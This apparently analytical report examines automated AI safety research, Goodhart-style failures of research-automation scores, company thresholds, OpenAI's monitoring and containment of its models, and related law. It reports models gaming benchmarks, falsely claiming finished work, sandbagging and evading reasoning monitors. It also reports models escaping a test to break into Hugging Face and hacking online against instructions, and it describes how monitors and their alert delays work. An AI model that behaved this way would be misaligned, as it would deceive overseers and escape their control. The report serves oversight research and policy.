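Chen and colleagues also started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. Agents may therefore not need an expert's ideas for this kind of problem, but they still need experts to define the failure and build good benchmarks, which people had done in advance.

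#### Cheating, and a weaker model aligning a stronger one

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, as agents also did in InnovationEval. The cheating monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the true number could be higher if the model misses some of its own cheating.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

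This comes closer to the plan of having each model align its successor, but the result probably overstates the agent's ability. Sonnet 5 was optimising for scores on Petri, an automated audit that served as an independent check in the main experiments. Anthropic's own training must also address problems outside these ten. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment is weak evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

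### Why alignment results are harder to check

The blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is stronger than the paper's, which omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The paper's title is more accurate, because agents can only work on a benchmark for a failure that somebody already knows how to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments and training particular models from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. The two Anthropic studies covered experiments and training but not conceptual research.

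*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that human judgement is least reliable on the kind of question alignment researchers must answer. To align a powerful model, they need to know whether it would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. This means they can't simply train, test and adjust the model, as they could to make it more capable. Instead, they use substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much the results prove. If people systematically misjudge this, agents trained to win their approval will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice, even without intending to deceive.

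Combining many results is also risky. Suppose ten studies each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are more likely than separate human teams to share such an assumption. In most sciences later work would expose the mistake, but here a company might already have deployed a dangerous model by then.

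Even measurable failures may take a long time to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and an agent can't test hundreds of ideas if each test takes that long. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability. Fortune reports that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up, and OpenAI agrees that nobody can assume it will.

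### Flawed researchers and shared tools

An automated safety researcher may have the faults it is supposed to fix. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The same behaviour in safety research could lead a company to believe it had solved a problem when it hadn't.

The danger grows if each model aligns the next. If each step independently had a 95% chance of going well, ten steps would all go well only about 60% of the time. Anthropic accepts that today's rare misalignment could compound in this way until people lose control. It also thinks that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed or, if they find none, be wise enough to stop development.

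The same agents can also make AI more capable. Software that searches for training methods to reduce deception could search for methods to improve coding if someone gave it a different benchmark. Even a good weak-to-strong method would have commercial uses, because it would help a company train models on tasks for which it has few correct answers. A company that builds an automated safety researcher will therefore have strong reasons to use it for other work.

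### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that agents don't need to do the vague and difficult parts. Wen and colleagues argue that giving agents the well-specified problems would leave people more time for the work that most needs their judgement. This is sensible, but Amdahl's law limits the gain. If half of alignment research is well-specified, automating that half would at most double the pace. Anthropic also hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents for tasks that people can't score well. Such methods would answer much of the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, but they would have to work on large models, and the one Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference.

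Bowkis and colleagues don't reject automation either. They propose testing agents on finished research projects whose outcomes the agents don't know. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with help from agents. This would measure how well people can check AI-made safety research, which neither Anthropic study did.

A defender could also say that capability researchers already use agents, so safety research would fall further behind without them. This is a convincing reason to use today's models for safety, but a much weaker one for hurrying to build stronger automated researchers, because it doesn't show that the next generation would solve more safety problems than it created.

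### Danger, product and safety in one score

Agents do almost the same task in PostTrainBench and the August study, training a small model until it scores better on a test. OpenAI used a shortened PostTrainBench as evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a danger threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same kind of skill to post-train Luna, a commercial product, and in Chen's study Claude used it to reduce deception. A PostTrainBench score can't show whether a company will use the skill more for commercial products or for reducing deception.

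Anthropic has used one result in two ways. It published the April experiment as alignment research and noted that the problem was unusually well suited to automation. In June, it called the experiment an open-ended research project and presented it as evidence that AI was taking over AI development. thezvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has also revised the filing for its stock-market listing to warn that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, a warning that investors may read as good news.

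Companies could make the scores easier to interpret by reporting how much of their agents' work goes to safety. OpenAI's September figures sort agents' output by activity, such as building or analysing, rather than by purpose. But OpenAI can count by purpose, since it reported that most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models from July 20 to August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. Those weeks were unusual, because OpenAI had just restricted its training system after agents compromised it. Regular reporting would show how much safety research benefits when agents improve.

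Evaluators could also test directly whether the skill carries over. They could give the same agents equal time and chips for a capability problem and an alignment problem, each with a recent human solution that the agents had not seen, as in InnovationEval. If the agents did much better on the capability problem, using them equally on both kinds of work would let safety research fall behind capabilities research.

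## Whether a danger indicator still warns once it is a development target

AI companies want automated researchers for their products, for faster development and for safety work, so nearly everyone who can raise a research-automation score has a reason to do so. Economists and social scientists studied how this kind of pressure affects a measure long before anyone tested AI systems.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

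Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the money supply. If it then tries to steer spending by controlling the money supply, banks and borrowers change their behaviour and the link weakens.

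The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997, writing about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, and too strong as a universal rule. Engineers have tried for years to make kernels faster, and timing a kernel in the company's own system is still a good way to measure its speed.

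The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it comes under, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests were useful under normal teaching but lost their value when the scores became the goal of teaching. Reinforcement learning on research tasks similarly makes the score the goal of training.

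Campbell's law also covers pressure to keep a score low. If a high score would oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a product, its managers have a reason to want a lower one. Pressure on scores can also distort the research itself, for example if teams choose projects that a computer can score because their agents look better on them.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which aiming at a proxy can break its link with the real goal. Here the proxy is a research-automation score, and the goal is to know how well a model can do AI research.

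Regressional Goodhart is caused by noise. The model with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its real ability is probably lower than the score suggests. If ability and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimated ability = average + (score − average) × V_ability / (V_ability + V_noise)

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that abilities vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5. A model that scores 20 points above average is then probably about 16 points better than average. Saved copies of a single model might differ in ability by only 1 point, however, and then a lead of 10 points is worth about 0.4. Fable 5's search for better checkpoints in InnovationEval was misleading for this reason.

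*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest type to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a test is can make this correction. But the correction assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if extreme errors are more common than extreme ability, a higher score can go with lower real ability among the highest scorers.

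GPT-5.5's fake kernel in KernelBench, which had a recorded speed-up of 374 times, is an error of this kind. If the other 249 kernels in the test were exactly as fast as PyTorch, it would raise the ordinary average speed-up to about 2.5 times, but it would raise the share of kernels that beat PyTorch by only 0.4 percentage points. So a warning based on the share of tasks passed is much harder to set off by accident than one based on an average speed-up.

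Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores go beyond the range in which anyone has checked the relationship between the score and what it is meant to indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In 2024, OpenAI expected that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could do many open-ended machine-learning tasks, but no such model existed yet. When high-scoring agents appeared, most submissions by three of the best-known agents ranked at the very bottom in medical imaging.

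In causal Goodhart, someone changes a cause of the score and the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which weakens the correlation between their results on two related tests. Engineering skill once helped models both win Kaggle medals and do research. If every leading model is now excellent at engineering, the remaining differences in research ability may come mostly from judgement, which Kaggle medals hardly measure.

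Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful, and here it does cover two different problems. A developer may tune its scaffold to a test, or a model may exploit the scoring program or hide what it can do. Outsiders can deal with the developer through rules and audits, but those don't help much if the model has fooled the developer's own staff.

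Models have only recently become capable of this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how far one can optimise an imperfect reward, left out adversarial effects because its models were too weak for such strategies. It warned that later models might manage them. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was extracting hidden source code from METR's tests, and GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to do so.

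### Training to the test and building the ability

A developer can raise a score in two ways, which much of the argument about Goodhart's law conflates. Training to the test raises the score without adding much ability, as when an agent in PostTrainBench copied test questions into its training data. Building the ability raises the score because the model has become better at research. In that case the score is still valid, just as a driving examiner is right to pass someone who learned to drive in order to pass the test.

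Most real training does some of both. For example, the small model that Yang's team trained on Kaggle tasks also improved on other data-science problems, but on little else. A test is still informative then if the evaluators know roughly how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

When a developer builds the ability, the reading stays true and Strathern's sentence is simply wrong. What weakens is the developer's willingness to treat the reading as a reason to stop. Suppose a company stops only if

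probability of danger × harm > benefit of continuing

If a developer counts the harm as twice the benefit of continuing, it will stop when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If it then hires staff, buys chips and makes promises to investors because it expects automated research, and the benefit of continuing grows by half, it will stop only above 75%. A test result that puts the probability of danger at 69% would have halted the project before these commitments but no longer does, though the test is just as accurate.

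A company is unlikely to be alarmed by a result that it planned. OpenAI announced its plan for an AI research intern more than a year before it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. It launched the model on the day of that rating, with input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The launch did not break OpenAI's policy, which requires safeguards for a High model but not a halt.

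### What an alarm and an all-clear are worth

The effect of targeting on a warning can be worked out with Bayes' rule. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous before anyone tests it. The test gives an alarm for 90% of dangerous models (the hit rate) and for 10% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate). The chance of danger after an alarm is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 69%

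and after silence it is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

Suppose developers now train to the test, so that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones pass it and trigger a warning. A model that passes then has only a 29% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails has a 0.6% chance. Training to the test has made passing weaker evidence of danger, but it has also made failing stronger evidence of safety. If weak models usually pass after so much practice, a model that still fails is probably very weak.

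InnovationEval has produced a strongly reassuring result. In Owen and Bye's trials, models fell short of the published result even when they knew the method behind it. This is better evidence of a limitation than a failure by models that had never seen the method.

| Situation | Danger before the test | Hit rate | False alarms | Danger after an alarm | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
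| No targeting | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Training to the test | 20% | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Building the ability | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 50% | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2.4% |
| Training to the test, with some dangerous models scoring low | 20% | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |

Building the ability changes the starting probability of danger but not the test's error rates. If that probability rises to 50%, an alarm becomes more trustworthy and the absence of one becomes less so. Training to the test has the reverse effect. Interpreting a high score therefore requires knowing what the developer has been doing as well as how the test works.

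The targeted test also gives an alarm more often, for 68% of models compared with 26% for the untargeted test. People who hear an alarm about two models out of three will probably stop paying attention, even though the absence of an alarm is more reassuring than under the untargeted test.

The last row shows the worrying case, where the hit rate falls because some dangerous models sandbag or their developers don't try hard to draw out their ability. At a 70% hit rate, the chance of danger is 23% after an alarm and 16% without one, so the result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. If the hit rate fell to 60%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the result would provide no information about the danger.

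### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

A low score is therefore stronger evidence of safety when developers and models try to score well. Developers have good reason to try, because high scores help them promote their models. For example, OpenAI supported its claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model for scientists with benchmark results, including a lead of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. But safety thresholds also give developers a reason to keep scores low.

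These pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different numbers. In July, OpenAI reported a 16-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol on its RSI Index but kept the model below High for self-improvement. Both statements may have been right, but Zhao Zhimin of the Chinese group Datawhale points out in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) that OpenAI has not published the index's full tasks, their weights or the formula combining them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the model's score of 57.9% was close to the High threshold or far below it.

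A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by giving the agent few hours, a basic scaffold and a single attempt. On PaperBench, o1 scored 13.2% in one set-up and 24.4% in another, so if OpenAI had set an alarm at 20%, the choice of set-up would have decided whether o1 triggered it. One check is to compare the settings a company uses in its safety tests with those it uses to get the scores in its product announcements.

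The wording of a published result matters too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report describe the company's acceleration. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

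METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

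By November, Anthropic had a reason to welcome a higher figure. It was about to sell shares to the public, and Salvaggio notes that it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR made the November estimate and used newer models, so the two figures don't establish that the company wanted a low number in August and a high one in November. But outsiders can't know in advance whether the pressure on a given number will be to raise it or lower it.

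A model may deliberately underperform on an evaluation. OpenAI's own tests found little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, while Sequitur Research found a lot, so thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is possible, but other outside evaluators also got mixed or weak results, and different tests can disagree for ordinary reasons. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. The card also discusses metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded.

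Sandbagging may be less of a problem for research tests than for biology tests because research is a development target. Developers reward models for succeeding at research tasks, and a model that held back would lose reward in training. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the NanoGPT test jumped, so it was almost certainly not hiding all of its skill there. However, a model that could tell a safety test from ordinary work might still hold back only on the safety test.

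### How the measures have fared

The comparison below covers the main tests and company thresholds. The fourth column gives saturation for tests and status for thresholds.

| Measure | Built by | Who pursues it | Saturated or reached | What followed | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | METR | Intology | Yes, by success rate | Broader assessment at Google | Helped Amazon and Google place models below thresholds |
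| MLE-bench | OpenAI | Agent builders and universities | Not fully | Corrected version | Part of the case for OpenAI's High rating |
| PaperBench | OpenAI | Developers reporting scores on the cheaper version | Nearly, on the cheaper version | Not among OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 | No known change |
| Time horizon | METR | OpenAI and Anthropic | Unreliable above 16 hours | Longer, more open-ended tasks | Changed forecasts |
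| NanoGPT and PostTrainBench | Contestants and outside researchers | Prime Intellect, MiniMax and others | No | Still in use | Part of the case for OpenAI's High rating |
| InnovationEval | Epoch AI | Nobody openly | No, but newer models probably know the answer | Further rounds planned | No known change |
| Anthropic's research tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly, by November 2025 | Staff surveys, then measured acceleration | Less confidence in a "low" risk rating |
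| OpenAI's High level | OpenAI | OpenAI | Reached in November 2026 | Critical level | More monitoring, and release went ahead |
| Google's acceleration level | Google | Google | Not reached | Still in use | No known change |

Companies have been able to use low scores to argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous. High scores have more often led to a harder test than to a restriction. Replacing a test is justified when the old one was too easy, as Anthropic's training-code task now is, but it has the same weakness as Google's freedom to move its alert thresholds. OpenAI's High rating is the clearest exception, because the company accepted the result and strengthened its controls.

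As its tests neared saturation in 2025, Anthropic turned to reports from its staff. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread complaining that the company had provided "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration". The thread's writer also suspected that the staff's estimates were inflated. Both complaints can be right, because the estimates were poor evidence that acceleration had happened, and without a test that models still failed, Anthropic had lost its best evidence against it.

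The replacements mostly measure the company instead of the model. They are somewhat less exposed to training on the test, since nobody can train a model on the answers to a staff survey and a faster rate of progress across many benchmarks is hard to fake. But they depend more on what companies choose to report, because only Anthropic can poll its researchers, whereas a university can run MLE-bench itself.

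### The case for treating scores as progress trackers only

Zhao comes close to arguing that these numbers are no longer warnings and only track progress. He reads the RSI Index as an internal composite that measures how well a model can take part in AI research. It doesn't show whether self-improvement has become recursive.

Zhao's example is AIDE², a self-improving agent system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on tasks they hadn't seen, and cheated less. But nobody showed that they were better at improving another version, so he counts this as improvement without proof of recursion.

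Salvaggio is more suspicious, treating the intelligence explosion as one of the promises that sustain the AI boom. Even thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, sees a possible problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now that people are "focusing on ECI as the metric". He thinks Anthropic's faster rise could partly reflect a shift of focus, as well as catching up with OpenAI.

This position is convincing for a composite whose contents are secret and for task tests that leading models have saturated, but much less so for measured acceleration. Although a model's commercial progress reveals little about the danger from biological weapons, fast progress is itself a large part of what people fear from AI research, and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. An accurate progress tracker is therefore also a danger indicator, though it can't show whether the next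 model will be safe.

### The case for relying on developers' own interest in measurement

A more optimistic view is that developers who want automated researchers now have a reason to measure them properly. Google applies this reasoning when it relies on records of its own progress. A company wastes computing power on useless experiments if it overrates its agents, and falls behind if it underrates them. Engineers who need a result may also get more out of a model than a safety tester with a deadline.

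METR's investigation supports part of this, because its most informative evidence came from Anthropic's internal data. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Developers also have more reason to measure output than oversight. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found no systematic reporting by AI companies of how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI's ideas contribute to improvements in their models. These figures, particularly the one for computing power, would be harder to inflate by practice than a benchmark score. The paper also treats research agents as a security risk, because they have insiders'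 access to a company's code, data and models, and someone who compromised one could influence future systems. A company could measure its agents' speed carefully and still know little about that risk.

Even a developer that measures well may not tell the public what it found. The two versions of Anthropic's August report are good evidence that companies will measure, which is the first half of the optimistic view, but also good evidence against relying on companies to publish the result in full.

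### The case for held-out tests, outside assessors and fixed consequences

The most demanding position is that an indicator stays useful only if evaluators hold back some of the tests, outsiders judge the results, and everyone knows beforehand what actions the results will lead to. Its defenders mostly argue for one or two of these conditions. Wen's survey of recursive self-improvement lists independent validation as one of the field's central constraints. METR has been working on outside assessment, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, argues that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access.

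A held-out test can restore much of the warning value lost in the Bayesian example. After an alarm from the targeted test, the chance of danger is 29%. Suppose evaluators then run a held-out test with the original rates, detecting 90% of dangerous models and raising false alarms on 10% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A second alarm raises the chance of danger to 79%, and no alarm lowers it to about 4%. The cheap public test is still useful for deciding which models need the expensive held-out test.

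It is hard to make two tests independent, because a model that sandbags on one may well sandbag on the other. Hidden tests reduced reward hacking in the AIDE² experiment but, as 虎嗅网 reports, did not eliminate it. Zhao recommends keeping the scoring program and the permission limits outside the control of the system being improved.

Outside assessors can examine questions that can't be answered by testing a single model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public judgement on the risk of losing control of the industry's systems. But an assessor who can't publish the evidence is asking the public to trust the assessor instead of the company. McCandlish says METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, which makes that easier to accept.

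Fixing consequences beforehand requires a threshold that outsiders can recognise. OpenAI says a model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. An outside team can set up such targets and watch, but it can't directly observe whether a model gives every OpenAI researcher as much help as a mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

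Campbell's law poses a serious difficulty for this position. The more firmly a company ties a severe consequence to a score, the more reason its staff have to keep the score down. Fixed consequences without held-out tests and outside assessors could therefore make an indicator worse. One solution is to match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. A 29% chance of danger could trigger only a further test by outsiders, which nobody has much reason to avoid, while a 79% chance could trigger restrictions.

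The rule would also have to specify how certain the company must be before it acts. In August, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling, and the company considered it plausible that it had already passed one. It would have had to act that month if the rule required action once a doubling was plausible, but not if the rule required the central estimate to reach 2. The public learned how close the estimate had been three months later.

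## What companies and governments do when a threshold is reached

When a company accepts that it has reached a research threshold, its safety policy determines part of what it has to change, and the law adds a little more. The company still has a lot of freedom to decide the rest.

Rules that apply only when a model is released miss much of the danger, because a model can help build its successor before any customer has used it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in July 2026, both involving models the public could not access. In one, versions of its models without the usual safeguards escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the answers to the test were stored. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark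 results private, hacked its way online and posted them.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists only security controls for a model that reaches High in self-improvement. For High in cybersecurity, it also lists protection against misuse before external release and protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. It is odd that the framework lists safeguards for internal use under cybersecurity but not under self-improvement, where most of the danger comes from a company's own use of the model.

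Other parts of the policy partly fill this gap. OpenAI applies the policy to some agents that only its own staff use, and suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in any category. GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached Critical in cybersecurity, so stricter rules applied to it anyway, and it is hard to tell which safeguards, if any, OpenAI added because of the self-improvement rating.

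OpenAI treats High mainly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt could be short, because OpenAI itself decides what is adequate. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

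On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, but it reported restarting its largest training run on August 28, and it began releasing Astra the following week. A Critical rating in self-improvement could similarly cause a delay of weeks.

Google's policy covers internal use more directly, but it requires a review of high-risk uses and not of further development, so Google could continue to train the model's successor.

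### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under that promise, if research had doubled in speed, Anthropic could have avoided a pause by arguing that its safeguards were good enough, but it would have had to pause if they were not. Under the new policy, it mainly has to write another report.

The best argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while the safety benefit depends on what its competitors do. If they continue at full speed, the pause may only put a less careful company in the lead. The argument against dropping it is that competitors always exist, so a company that accepts this reasoning never has to stop. A promise is also most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one six months before judging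 it plausible that AI had already doubled the pace of its research.

OpenAI's policy contains a narrower exception for competition. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The confirmation requirement would be hard to meet for self-improvement, because a company can seldom verify what a competitor's unreleased models do.

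### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating on the day it released the model, so outsiders could not examine the rating or the safeguards before customers could use it. OpenAI's staff had already been using the model, under controls that thezvi describes as similar to those for external use.

The safeguards have to address the two dangers in OpenAI's threat model, which are corrupted research and a model running without authorisation. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes wider monitoring for misalignment and stronger containment during internal training and testing. Thezvi called these steps "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

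OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, divides the controls by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. During internal use, it tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that the environments for training frontier models no longer have live internet access. OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

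Deciding to give the order may take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring worked in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that can run many commands a minute could therefore continue for up to an hour after the detectors first flag a problem.

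OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory that monitored everything would lose about a sixth of its capacity for other work (0.2/1.2), which is substantial but much less than it would lose by stopping research altogether.

These controls guard better against a model running without authorisation than against corrupted research. Containment is looser once OpenAI staff use a model internally, because they can give it access to Slack (the company's messaging system), code and infrastructure. IT之家 reports that monitoring at this stage focuses on attempts to get around security limits and on data leaks. An agent that chose slightly unsuitable training data, or left a failed experiment out of its summary, would do neither. To catch such problems, OpenAI would need people or other models to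 repeat some of the work.

Monitoring also depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. thezvi thinks monitors can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, though he doesn't expect this to last. The detectors that inspect the model's internal activity may help, since they don't rely on what it writes.

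So far, OpenAI has stopped more work because of its models' misbehaviour than because of their research ability. The company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Bloomberg (2026) reports, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI has not said that GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement delayed its release.

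### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers moved most of the computing power to other models. OpenAI's figures also imply how much of the work had been on Astra, since a 17.2% rise for other models made up for about 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models. If x is Astra's share of the total just before the restriction, then

0.172 × (1 − x) = 0.85 × 0.592 × x

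and x is about 25%. The restriction therefore removed about 15% of the total computing power from Astra, and researchers moved nearly 13% to other models.

The effect on research depends on how useful the replacement work was. If an hour of computing on another model was worth as much as an hour on Astra, the restriction reduced the value of this work by about 2%. If it was worth half as much, the reduction was nearly 9%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer. Researchers would presumably have chosen the other experiments first if they had thought them equally valuable, so the reduction was probably more than 2%.

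The data cover only one week and only reinforcement learning. Some of the fall may also have been unrelated to slowing research, because most of the Astra work in the preceding weeks had tested safety and security improvements, and some of those tests may have ended. Restricting a dangerous model can also delay work to make it safer. OpenAI tried to limit such delays by moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

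A broader restriction, which researchers could not avoid by switching models, had a larger effect. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter limits. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

A ban on using GPT-6.2 Astra for research would probably be easy to get around, because researchers could switch to GPT-6.2 Sol, which many OpenAI employees already use by default and which is not rated High in self-improvement. A company that wanted to slow its research would need to limit total computing power for frontier experiments, or reserve the chips freed by new controls for safety work. OpenAI comes close to the second idea when it argues that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use this freed computing power.

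### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law covers developers' internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of that use to the state. The law does not name AI R&D automation as a catastrophic risk.

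OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework defines the risks it covers by their consequences, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Automated research fits this definition poorly, because a company whose research doubles in speed may become much more dangerous without any incident.

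The document applies to models that OpenAI has released. It also applies "in some cases internally", to the risk of models getting around oversight. Self-improvement comes under loss of control, which has three tiers. In the second tier, a model has about as much impact as an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. None of the tiers refers to the speed of research, although OpenAI's Critical threshold does. The tiers also combine ability with evasion, so it is unclear where a model that was a brilliant researcher but hid nothing would belong.

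The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to naming the danger. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that companies should consider as sources of risk. Companies must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But these duties apply to models for the EU market, so they might not cover a model that a company never intends to sell.

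New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. This rule would apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not to an internal survey showing that AI had doubled the pace of research, because that would not be an incident.

Under these rules, companies largely write their own thresholds. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, so companies can still drop a promise, though it is harder to do so quietly.

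### Mandatory tracking and slower development

OpenAI wants governments to require public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would fill the clearest gap in the present laws, because it would cover the pace of research as well as the harm a model has done. The figures would be most useful if the law specified in advance which ones to report and covered unreleased models. They would still only inform people, and someone would have to decide what pace was too fast.

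Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. He hopes that, until companies share safety standards, voluntary slowdowns will become common. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

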